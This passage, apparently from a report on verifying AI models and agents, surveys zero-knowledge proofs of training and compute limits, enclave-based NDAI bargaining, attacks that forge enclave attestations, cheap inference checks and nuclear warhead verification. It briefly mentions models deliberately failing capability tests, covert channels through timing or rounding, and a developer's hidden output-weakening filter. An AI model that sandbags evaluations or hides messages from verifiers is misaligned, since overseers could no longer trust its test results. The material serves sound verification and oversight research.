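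A signed offer from another customer is better evidence of the seller's minimum price than an invoice. If a binding offer of 37 for the same goods is still open, the seller has no reason to accept less from anyone else. The buyer then has to trust only that the other customer is real and able to pay.

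## Proofs of training and limits on the compute behind a model

Test scores cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do, so a party that wants to reassure a rival might instead prove something about how it made the model, such as how much computing went into training. If nobody has used fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model that can break into well-defended computers, then a proof that a model's training took fewer is some evidence that it can't do this either. This evidence holds even if the model deliberately fails tests.

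The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10<sup>25</sup> training operations for models that may pose systemic risk, but regulators rely on developers to report their own totals, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

A party could also prove that certain material was missing from the training data. A model trained without texts on making nerve agents can probably provide less information about the subject, although it might derive some from ordinary chemistry. A user can also paste a document on the subject into the prompt.

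### What existing proofs of training cover

Training is a long series of steps. In each one, the model predicts the next tokens in a batch of text, a backward pass computes how much each weight contributed to the errors, and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly. To prove a whole run, the trainer has to prove all three computations for every step.

So far researchers have proved training only for small models or for light fine-tuning. The first practical proofs, from 2023, covered logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with about 1,000 parameters. A 2024 system called Kaizen proves the training of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, but each training step takes 882 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take more than three months. ZKAudit also proves training for models of a similar size. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), ZKAudit's users first prove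 that the committed weights came from training on a committed dataset, and auditors can then ask further questions about both. A system like this could show that certain data was absent from the training set.

For language models, proofs of training have so far reached fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that a system called VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a thousand steps would take 34 to 69 hours. Another system, VFT, can combine its proofs of single steps into one certificate for an entire fine-tuning run.

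### What zkLLMPoT certifies

The certificate in Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT covers only an evaluation of the finished weights, not the training itself, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". Making the certificate takes the same time whether the model trained for a hundred steps or a million. Xia and colleagues therefore class zkLLMPoT as an audit of training.

As with the benchmark tests, the trainer commits to the weights before it sees the auditor's texts. It then proves that the model's loss on those texts falls within an agreed range. It can also commit to an earlier version of the model and prove that the new one does better.

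The choice of texts matters a good deal. In experiments that Liang and colleagues cite, extra training improved a model's predictions on biomedical text but worsened them on the kind of text it had started with, where its loss rose from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who sent only biomedical texts would have missed that increase.

For a 512-token text on one A100 GPU, proving takes from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. The larger model has 104 times as many parameters but takes only 8.3 times as long, because much of the work goes into attention scores, whose number doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. Committing to the weights, which is done only once, takes about another half hour for the 13-billion-parameter model. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. The proving times are again sums of separate timings for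 each operation, some of them interpolated, so a complete proof might take longer.

The certificate is no help with a ceiling on compute, because somebody who had stolen the weights could produce it without having trained anything.

### A design for checking a full-scale run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do aim at the training itself. They want a developer to be able to prove that a run on thousands of GPUs followed a procedure it had committed to beforehand, without revealing the data, the weights or the model's architecture. Their paper is a design, and nobody has built the full system. It works like this:

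1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves one complete training step on them.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate numbers in every layer at every step. The developer publishes the hashes in a chain, so that it cannot change an early entry without changing all the later ones.
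3. Devices on the cables between the servers hash the traffic. Without these independent witnesses, the developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.
4. Once the record is fixed, the auditor reveals a random selection of steps, layers and numbers. The developer reruns those parts from stored weights and proves in zero knowledge that the selected numbers match the published hashes and follow from the declared arithmetic.

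The first commitment includes a limit on compute. Each later proof adds the operations in its step to a running total and shows that the total is still below the limit.

The system checks the decimal arithmetic that GPUs perform, rather than a whole-number version of it. This rules out shortcuts such as Freivalds' check, because the sum of rounded decimals can depend on the order in which they are added. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Freivalds' check adds the same numbers in two different orders, so it would reject correct work.

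Instead, the proof repeats the GPU's sequence of multiplications and additions for 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. A developer that falsified only a few entries would probably not be caught.

### What the checks would cost and what they would miss

Even with this sampling, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full training step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run would then cost $1.4 billion, for a model that cost about $100 million to train. The auditor therefore checks only some steps. Checking ten full steps and running many smaller checks would cost about $326,000.

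If the auditor checks 1,000 steps and the developer cheated on 1% of all steps, the chance of missing all the cheating is about 4 in 100,000. But if the developer cheated on one step in 100,000, the auditor has only a 1% chance of finding it. This hardly matters for a compute limit, since one extra step uses almost no extra compute.

Hiding a lot of compute is harder. A model wider than declared would not fit the committed weights, and one with extra layers would give results that don't match the declared architecture. A developer that trained on ten times the declared data would use undeclared text in 90% of its steps, so two random checks would catch it 99% of the time. Extra steps would show up as extra traffic between the servers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that enforcing only a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

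Ruling out small amounts of data is much harder. Their design samples documents from the committed dataset and runs a public classifier on them. If the classifier flags none of 3,000 documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would flag fewer than about 1 in 1,000 overall. A dataset of a billion documents could therefore still contain almost a million that the classifier would flag.

The reported overhead for the training itself is 2% to 10%. The largest part comes from forcing GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, so that a rerun gives the identical result. In the team's measurements on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model running on eight H100s, this slowed training by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with sequences of 8,192. The rest of the training overhead and all the proving overhead are estimates. The 2% to 10% range also leaves out a common way of splitting each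 layer between the GPUs in one server. For that method, the repeatable settings the team tested cut communication speed by at least 64%.

The biggest gap is the backward pass, for which no one has produced a zero-knowledge proof for a full language model in ordinary GPU arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Their next target is a model with only a million parameters. Their design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning after the main training, or runs spread over several data centres. A run of this size might also contain hundreds of random hardware errors that look like tampering. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years.

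zkLLMPoT proves a result that the finished model achieves. This design, if it works, would give strong statistical evidence about a training run from a sample of its steps, but neither method proves a whole run.

### From compute to capability

Suppose that an auditor could verify the compute total perfectly. How much would it say about what the model can do?

A fixed limit on training compute blocks less each year, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. If they halved the compute needed every year, a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations three years from now would match one trained with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. The limit would have to fall to an eighth of its level over those three years to keep blocking the same abilities.

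Even the right initial limit is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI. Of the four that name a figure, one would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, one above 10<sup>25</sup> and two above 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousandfold range.

A developer can also move computation outside the training run that the proof covers. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The small model's run may use little compute because most of the computation went into training the larger model, so a limit also has to count the compute behind the training data.

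Later fine-tuning also takes little compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, less than a ten-thousandth of a 10<sup>25</sup> limit. That fine-tuning could teach the model a skill it lacked when the auditor signed off. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare has a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for training after the main run.

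A model also uses compute when it runs. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, so the same model could reason for a million tokens with 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, one fifty-millionth of the training limit. Its owner could also run it a thousand times and keep the best answer.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, accept that a rule about compute may miss its aim, and they doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that others can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. A compute ceiling suits this purpose reasonably well, but it is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a particular skill, especially a narrow one that a small model could learn.

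### Runs that nobody declares

A perfect proof about one training run doesn't rule out other runs. A state could train a modest model under full inspection and a much stronger one somewhere else.

Baker and colleagues therefore say that the verifier, besides checking the declared runs, has to account for all the computing in known data centres and establish that there are no large hidden ones.

The first task is to compare the computation a data centre could have done with the computation its owner can prove. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and might reach 40% of that in real training. A data centre with 10,000 of them could then perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. If its owner can prove only 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the rest is enough for a secret run above a 10<sup>25</sup> limit. The verifier can estimate how busy the chips were from their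 power use, and rerun parts of the declared work to check that it was real.

But honest owners' accounts of their compute also have gaps. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10<sup>25</sup> operations may have used 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A dishonest owner could claim that the extra operations were such repetition when it had used them for something else.

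Finding hidden data centres is harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, unless someone has tried to hide it. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container.

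At the same 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a little under ten months. A site that satellites would probably miss could therefore already reach a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>. Tracking new chips from the factory would help, since only a few companies can make them, but it wouldn't find chips that somebody had already hidden.

### Who needs these proofs

The natural users are states and large companies. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) suggests that the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty without revealing their secrets, or that a state could show that its civilian data centres are not doing military work. Developers could show regulators that their training data contains no dangerous knowledge, and could be more confident that their competitors were following the same safety rules.

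These parties can negotiate for months or years, let inspectors attach devices to their cables, and spend a few million dollars, which is a small addition to the cost of a large training run. Two AI agents working out a contract cannot do any of this. They also cannot start the process once they meet, because the developer has to make the commitments before training begins.

An agent could still use a certificate that its developer had obtained earlier. The agent would have to prove that it was running the certified weights, and with a system like FlashProve the developer would also have to prove that the whole-number version of the weights came from the certified ones. This might be worthwhile in a bargain about restraint, for example if one side wanted assurance that the other's agent could not break into its computers. It would not help a buyer find out whether the seller's floor is 10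 or 37.

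## NDAI agreements and secure hardware as a substitute for proofs

Before a seller can make a zero-knowledge proof, somebody has to decide which fact to prove. This is difficult when the buyer doesn't know what it is buying. In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) imagine a seller who proves that a hidden object can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel. The buyer expects a forklift, but the object is an elephant. To be safe, the buyer would have to think of every relevant question, and a seller who proved all the answers would have given most of the secret away. Even one proved fact can help a competitor. During the Second World War, news of a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

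Stephenson and colleagues propose that two AI agents examine the whole secret inside a sealed computer, which deletes everything if the agents fail to agree. The name NDAI is a play on NDA, short for non-disclosure agreement.

### Selling an idea without giving it away

The proposal addresses a problem that the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow described around 1960. An investor will not pay for an idea without knowing what it is, but once the inventor reveals it, the investor can use it without paying. Patents and ordinary non-disclosure agreements help only in part, because the inventor has to notice misuse and then prove it in court.

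In the model, an invention is worth *ω*, a number between 0 and 1 that only the inventor knows. Without an investor, the inventor can earn only a fraction *α* of this. An investor who sees the invention can use it without paying, so the inventor shows nothing and earns *αω*, and the investor earns nothing. The sealed computer changes this as follows:

1. The inventor gives its agent the invention, and the investor gives its agent a budget.
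2. Inside the computer, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the computer releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor.
4. If either refuses, or time runs out, the computer deletes the session.

The agents divide the gain from the deal equally, so the price is

*αω* + (*ω* − *αω*)/2 = *ω*(1 + *α*)/2.

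If the invention is worth 0.8 and the inventor could earn 0.4 without the investor, the price is 0.6, which leaves each of them 0.2 better off than with no deal. Stephenson and colleagues prove that, with secure hardware and agents that serve their owners faithfully, the only equilibrium is full disclosure and a sale at this price. The hardware serves the same purpose as DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional devices, because the investor's side sees the secret only once it can no longer exploit it.

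Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule this out, because the inventor has nothing to lie about when the investor's agent can examine the invention and both sides know *α*.

### Spending caps and agents that make mistakes

Real agents will sometimes misjudge an invention and offer the wrong price. The damage is limited because the investor's agent cannot spend more than its budget and the inventor's agent rejects any offer below its share.

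Suppose the inventor's share is 60% and the investor's agent adds to every offer a random error spread evenly between −*E* and *E*. Without a budget, the investor stops gaining on average once *E* reaches 0.4. With a budget of 0.6, the correct price for the most valuable possible invention, the investor keeps gaining on average until *E* reaches 0.6.

In this example, half the deals fail, because half of all errors are negative and the inventor's agent rejects those offers. Stephenson and colleagues' conclusion that the two limits preserve most of the gains from trade is therefore too generous here. The investor could tell its agent to offer slightly more, but in the case they work out, this would cost the investor more than it gained from the rescued deals, because the inventor's share is always above one half in the model. Both sides still do better than they would with no sale.

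In the running example, the seller's agent has a floor of 37 and the buyer's agent has a budget of 52, so an equal split gives a price of 44.5. If the buyer's agent offers 60 by mistake, the budget caps the offer at 52, and if it offers 30, the seller's agent refuses. Under the model's rule, the seller's agent would also refuse 42 because it is below the equal-split price, and a deal worth 15 would be lost. A seller's agent that accepted any offer of at least 37 would prevent this loss, but the buyer would then have a reason to tell its agent to offer 37.

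A seller's floor is harder to check than an invention because the seller may enter a false figure. However, the seller can also bring its records into the computer, including invoices, accounts and offers from other customers. The buyer's agent can read them all and ask follow-up questions, such as whether the supplier later paid a rebate. If no deal follows, the buyer never sees the records. A zero-knowledge proof could cover a signed invoice, but it would cover the rebate only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

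### Checking a sealed computer from a distance

The sealed computer is a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave. The processor encrypts a program's memory with keys that the machine's operator never holds. Recent Nvidia chips extend this protection to the GPU, so an enclave can hold a large language model.

Somebody far away can check which program an enclave is running through remote attestation:

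1. Each chip contains a secret signing key, and the chip's maker certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When a program starts, the chip hashes it.
3. The program creates a new key for receiving secrets. The chip signs a report containing the hash, the new public key and a random number from the person checking, which shows that the report is fresh.
4. That person checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the agreed program, and encrypts the secrets so that only this program can read them.

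When a model runs on a GPU, the processor and the GPU each supply a report, and the GPU releases its keys only after both reports pass, as Asad and Grunseid explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Two rivals could use an enclave to let their models inspect each other. They agree on a short program, check its hash, and encrypt their weights so that only that program can read them. The program lets each model question the other, test it and examine its internal activity. It then asks each model for a yes or no, outputs one bit that is 1 only if both said yes, and deletes everything else. The models can decide what to ask as they go, which a proof of a fixed predicate does not allow.

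The rivals have to choose the program carefully, because even one bit can reveal a secret. A dishonest buyer could send in a model that outputs yes only if the seller's floor is below 40. The program should also return its answer at a fixed time, since a model that could delay the answer could use the delay to pass extra information to its owner.

### Agents that do not trust the enclave

An agent cannot detect what hardware it is running on and has to rely on text that someone gives it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models act as an inventor's agent and used another model to score how much each revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The enclave and its attestation were simulated.

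| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.45 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation, but a successful one had different effects across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o revealed far less than before. Bottazzi and Park also report that in a trial with the board game Diplomacy, agents that could negotiate under NDAI rules formed fewer and weaker alliances. Owners could check the attestation with ordinary software and then instruct their agents to disclose. Without such instructions, the models tested fell far short of the full disclosure in Stephenson and colleagues' theorem.

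### A few per cent instead of seventy times

Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company that sells confidential computing, ran models on the same Nvidia B200 server with the protection on and off. With well-configured software, it reduced speed by about 1% to 3%. With standard software, it reduced speed by 30% to 40% in some set-ups, mainly because the processor had to encrypt every command it sent to the GPU. The GPU's own calculations did not slow down.

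*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured a larger slowdown on a rented H100. A model with 7 billion parameters slowed by 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second, and one with 30 billion slowed by 17.5%.

FlashProve, by comparison, needs 70 to 95 times the GPU time of an ordinary run. The thousand-question test that takes 2.6 hours to prove on one H100 would take about two minutes to run normally, and an enclave would add less than half a minute. An enclave can also run the original floating-point model, pick tokens at random and handle texts far longer than 1,024 tokens. A seller could therefore certify how its agent performed over a whole day of programming, which current proofs cannot do.

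### Forged reports and stolen secrets

A seller could forge an attestation with a signing key that the chip maker has certified, whereas forging a zero-knowledge proof would require breaking the mathematics behind it. The maker could certify a fake chip, or a government could order it to. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so China might not trust their certifications in an arms-control agreement with the United States.

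An attacker can also extract a key from a genuine chip. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The parts cost less than $1,000, and the researchers recovered attestation keys from fully updated machines, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Anyone with such a key can run a model outside an enclave, read everything it does, and still produce a valid report that it is inside one. Nvidia's GPU protection relies on the same Intel and AMD processors, so the attack defeats it too, according to SecurityWeek.

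Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reported that neither planned to issue a fix. Both companies consider attacks that require physical access to the memory to be outside the scope of their enclaves' protection.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a small circuit board that an attacker can install in minutes. The board drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data that still decrypts correctly. The researchers used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's current enclaves. They coordinated publication with Intel and AMD.

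These attacks make it hard to decide where to put the machine. A seller who hosts it could forge reports, while a buyer who hosts it could steal the weights. A neutral data centre would keep the machine out of both parties' hands, but its operator could carry out the same attacks.

Some attacks don't require physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a dishonest cloud operator could use software alone to read and change protected memory on AMD machines and forge their reports. Another attack, *SKYFALL*, leaks data from AMD enclaves, and AMD has registered it as a vulnerability.

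Even a genuine report does not prove which machine is at the other end of the connection. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

### How valuable a secret an enclave can hold

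Stephenson and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the hardware is secure for secrets up to a certain value. To raise that value, they suggest splitting the secret among enclaves run by different providers, much as the Danish farmers' computers split their bids. If five providers hold shares and any three shares can reconstruct the secret, three providers would have to conspire to recover it.

Let *q* be the chance that the conspirators get caught and *C* the penalty for each. Conspiring does not pay if each provider's expected share of the secret is no larger than its expected penalty:

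(1 − *q*)*ω*/3 ≤ *qC*.

Stephenson and colleagues put *q* at 4.4%, based on a 0.5% chance of detecting a single breach and the assumption that larger conspiracies are much easier to detect. They set *C* at $7.5 billion, the estimated value of a provider's entire enclave business. With these values, the providers can safely hold a secret worth up to about $1 billion.

They call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the limit is sensitive to them. It would fall to about $200 million if the chance of detecting a single breach were 0.1%. The calculation also leaves out outsiders, such as a thief with a $1,000 device, who has no enclave business to lose but would need access to three machines. Stephenson and colleagues recommend additional evidence that each machine is in a known data centre.

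An enclave is probably secure enough for a single sale of about $22, the average in Anthropic's bargaining experiment, because breaking into it would cost more than the secret is worth. The weights of a leading AI model could be worth more than $1 billion, so their owner has a good reason to prefer a zero-knowledge proof, which it can make on its own premises without giving anyone else even an encrypted copy of the weights.

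### Opening random parts of a run

A customer may only want to know whether a provider has swapped in a cheaper model. Several methods can check this without an enclave or a full proof, but they give weaker guarantees.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to every intermediate number in a run. The verifier picks one number in the last layer at random. The provider opens it, along with the numbers and weights that produced it, and the verifier repeats the calculation. The verifier then picks one of those earlier numbers and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the prompt.

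For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof on the same computer. The verifier took 12 milliseconds to check the opened path and had to download about 3.4 MB of data, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM.

The method relies on a different model producing different numbers almost everywhere, so nearly any path will expose it. Tests with two closely related versions of Llama-2-7B supported this. But a provider that runs the right model and alters only a few numbers would probably escape detection. If it changes one number in a layer of 4,096, checking a single path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave open the problem of protecting against every kind of cheating with language models.

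### Rerunning the model and allowing for rounding

A verifier that has the weights can run the model again, but rounding on GPUs often makes honest reruns differ. In one test, a model that always picked the highest-scoring token still gave 80 different replies across 1,000 runs of the same prompt.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measures how large the differences are. The provider and the verifier use the same random numbers to choose tokens, which makes more than 98% of the tokens match. Where two tokens differ, the verifier compares their scores after adding the random numbers. If the verifier's token scores 12.31 and the provider's token scores 12.30, rounding can explain the difference. If the provider's token scores 9, rounding probably can't explain it, and a run of such gaps suggests that the provider used a different model or different settings.

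With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished the original models from versions with weights compressed to 4 bits. It had more trouble detecting very small changes to how a model picks its tokens, especially when the provider and the verifier used different GPUs. The method adds no computation for the provider, but the verifier needs the complete model and prompt.

The allowance for rounding may be unnecessary. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that, except with a few older software routines, reruns matched to the last bit if the provider recorded its hardware, its software and how many requests it had processed together. An exact match also prevents a provider from hiding messages in differences that look like rounding errors.

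### Hiding test tokens in an encrypted prompt

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on systems that run a model on a prompt the provider cannot read. The user hides three extra tokens at random places in the prompt and already knows what the right model should output for them. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test, so it cannot use another model without risking detection. It could still skip a few tokens and hope they weren't the test, so a second version also adds a hidden signal to all the other tokens.

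The second version took 22 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM. It no longer has a speed advantage, because FlashProve can certify a reply of several hundred tokens from a much larger model in about a minute, though on a faster GPU. However, Pal and colleagues' method keeps the user's prompt private, which FlashProve is not designed to do.

It also needs more trust, because somebody reliable has to prepare the list of correct outputs and the fast version splits the work between two servers that must not pool their data. The user recovers the hidden signal correctly for about 99% of tokens. If mistakes on different tokens were independent, 72% of 128-token prompts would contain at least one mistake even with an honest provider, so the user would have to tolerate some mismatches.

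### Who can use the cheaper checks

None of these three methods suits rivals who want to keep their weights secret. Karvonen and colleagues' verifier needs all the weights, Pal and colleagues assume the weights are public, and each check in Anchuri and colleagues' method reveals some of them. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving in zero knowledge that the opened numbers are correct, instead of showing them. This would hide the weights and should still take much less computation than proving the whole run, but they have not built it. Rivals could also put the verifier in an enclave, where it could rerun a sample of the work and report only whether the sample passed, but they would then have to trust the hardware again.

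In a negotiation, the buyer also cannot rerun the seller's agent to check its messages, even if the agent uses a model that anyone can download, because the prompt includes the seller's private instructions. The seller knows the whole prompt, so if it rents computing power to run its agent, it can use these checks to make sure that the host has not replaced the model with a cheaper one that bargains badly.

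## Nuclear warhead inspection and the problem of a replaced model

A seller can prove a fact about one model and then use a different model in the bargaining. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because a country could hand over fake warheads for dismantling and keep the real ones.

Past treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, and inspectors could check those limits by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered stored warheads would need a way to check what is inside a container, but no country will let foreign inspectors see how its warheads work. One solution is an information barrier, a machine that measures the object and shows only a green or a red light. The owner may still fear that the machine records secrets, and the inspector may fear that it shows green whatever is inside. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015),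 in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, doubt that both sides can ever fully trust the same machine.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a different method in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It compares two objects without recording the secret measurements of either.

### Comparing two objects without measuring them

Glaser, Barak and Goldston's earlier paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles. Suppose Alice has two bags of 37 marbles each and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number without telling him what it is. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles into both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket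 of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both.

If the random number was 80, Bob finds 117 marbles in each bucket. He learns that the bags match, but if the random numbers run from 0 to 99, he also learns that each bag holds at least 117 − 99 = 18 marbles. Fisch, Freund and Naor (2014), in *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties*, remove this leak. For every pair of buckets, Alice prepares a second pair with 100 more marbles in each bucket, and she uses whichever pair will bring the total to between 100 and 199. Every total in that range is then equally likely, as long as the bags hold fewer than 100 marbles each.

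For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. The detectors contain a clear gel with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They have no electronics that either side could tamper with. The inspection works like this:

1. The two sides agree on how many bubbles a detector should show if nothing stands between it and the neutron source, say 1,200.
2. The host, working alone, finds out how many bubbles each detector would gain behind a warhead. It exposes the detectors in advance so that they already contain the rest of the 1,200.
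3. The inspector chooses the angle of the objects and decides at random which set of detectors goes behind which object.
4. The host turns on the neutron source, and both sides monitor it to make sure that it delivers the agreed dose.
5. They count the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector shows about 1,200.

An inch of steel, for example, stops 44% of the neutrons used in the laboratory test described below. A detector behind it would gain about 672 bubbles, so the host preloads 528 to bring the total to about 1,200, the number a detector would gain with nothing in front of it. If the host presents an inch of aluminium instead, which stops only 27%, the detector gains 876 and ends up with 1,404. Random variation is about 35 bubbles either way, so the inspector would notice the difference. If the objects match, the inspector sees about 1,200 bubbles and learns nothing about the design.

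The host could preload one set of detectors to suit a fake, but it doesn't know which object the inspector will use that set on. With one real object and one fake, the host has a 50% chance of going undetected. If 25 objects are supposed to match a reference and one is fake, the chance falls to 1 in 26, or about 4%. If the host is caught, the mismatch also leaves a pattern in the detectors that may reveal part of the secret design.

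### The laboratory test

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method on two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium cover. They preloaded seven detectors to match one arrangement of cubes, then tested that arrangement and four altered ones.

With the matching arrangement, the counts varied randomly around the agreed total, as they should. The test clearly detected when the team swapped the left and right sides, added a steel cube or removed one. The fourth alteration, replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one, was harder to detect. The result differed from a match by an amount that chance alone would produce 1.3% of the time. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter test or more repetitions for differences this small.

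The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. A real inspection would also have to allow for the test sometimes missing a mismatch. With ten objects and a test that misses 10% of mismatches, a cheating host's chance of escaping detection could be as high as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. Repeating the test would reduce this chance.

### A match with the wrong object

The method shows that objects match, but not that they are warheads. A panel at Sandia National Laboratories reviewed the proposal in 2014. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) point out that even if every declared object matched, all of them could be equivalent to an empty container. The inspector therefore needs at least one reference object it already believes is a warhead, which Sandia Lab News calls a "golden" warhead. A later method, described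 in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, can also compare the isotopes in two objects, but it still needs a genuine reference.

The inspector could choose the reference warhead from a missile in service, since a country is unlikely to rely on a missile with a dummy warhead. Someone then has to guard the reference so that it can't be swapped. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes tracking warheads with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs instead of intrusive inspections. Such records can be consistent with each other and with a treaty, but connecting each entry to a real warhead still requires evidence from outside the cryptography.

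Checking whether two copies of an AI model are identical is easy, because comparing their hashes involves no random noise. It is still difficult to show that the file being checked is the model that will act.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda cites the work on physical zero-knowledge proofs in connection with this difficulty. In its example, two robots play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but a robot whose program outputs "cooperate" might still press "defect". In an online discussion about conflict between AIs, a reader asked how an AI that is offered a copy of another AI to inspect can tell that the copy is true. One of the people who had suggested such inspections replied that he knew of no paper on open-source game theory that really answered this. Another participant pointed out that even code read directly from a running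 machine could be a modified copy of a more powerful original.

After a valid proof, the owner can still change the weights, change the system around them, or act through something else.

### Weights that change after the proof

A proof of a test score applies to the weights in the commitment. It does not stop the owner from later training the model further or loading another one. Proofs about the new weights will not match the old commitment, so the change is detectable, but somebody has to ask for those proofs.

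In the running example, the seller might prove on Monday that its agent refuses every offer from 0 to 29. If the buyer makes an offer on Tuesday and receives a refusal without a proof, the buyer doesn't know whether the same agent sent it. By Wednesday, the seller might have replaced that agent with one that accepts 20.

### Filters and prompts around the same weights

An AI agent also has instructions, memory and tools, and separate programs may filter the model's inputs and outputs. The owner can change any of these without changing the weights.

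Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several filters of this kind. Most openly sent risky requests to an older model, but one secretly weakened Fable's answer when a classifier, a separate program that sorts requests, detected work on building the most advanced language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original documentation, which stated that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards.

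Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page document and estimated it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers objected strongly, and that within about a day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Such requests now go to an older model, and users of Anthropic's apps see a notice.

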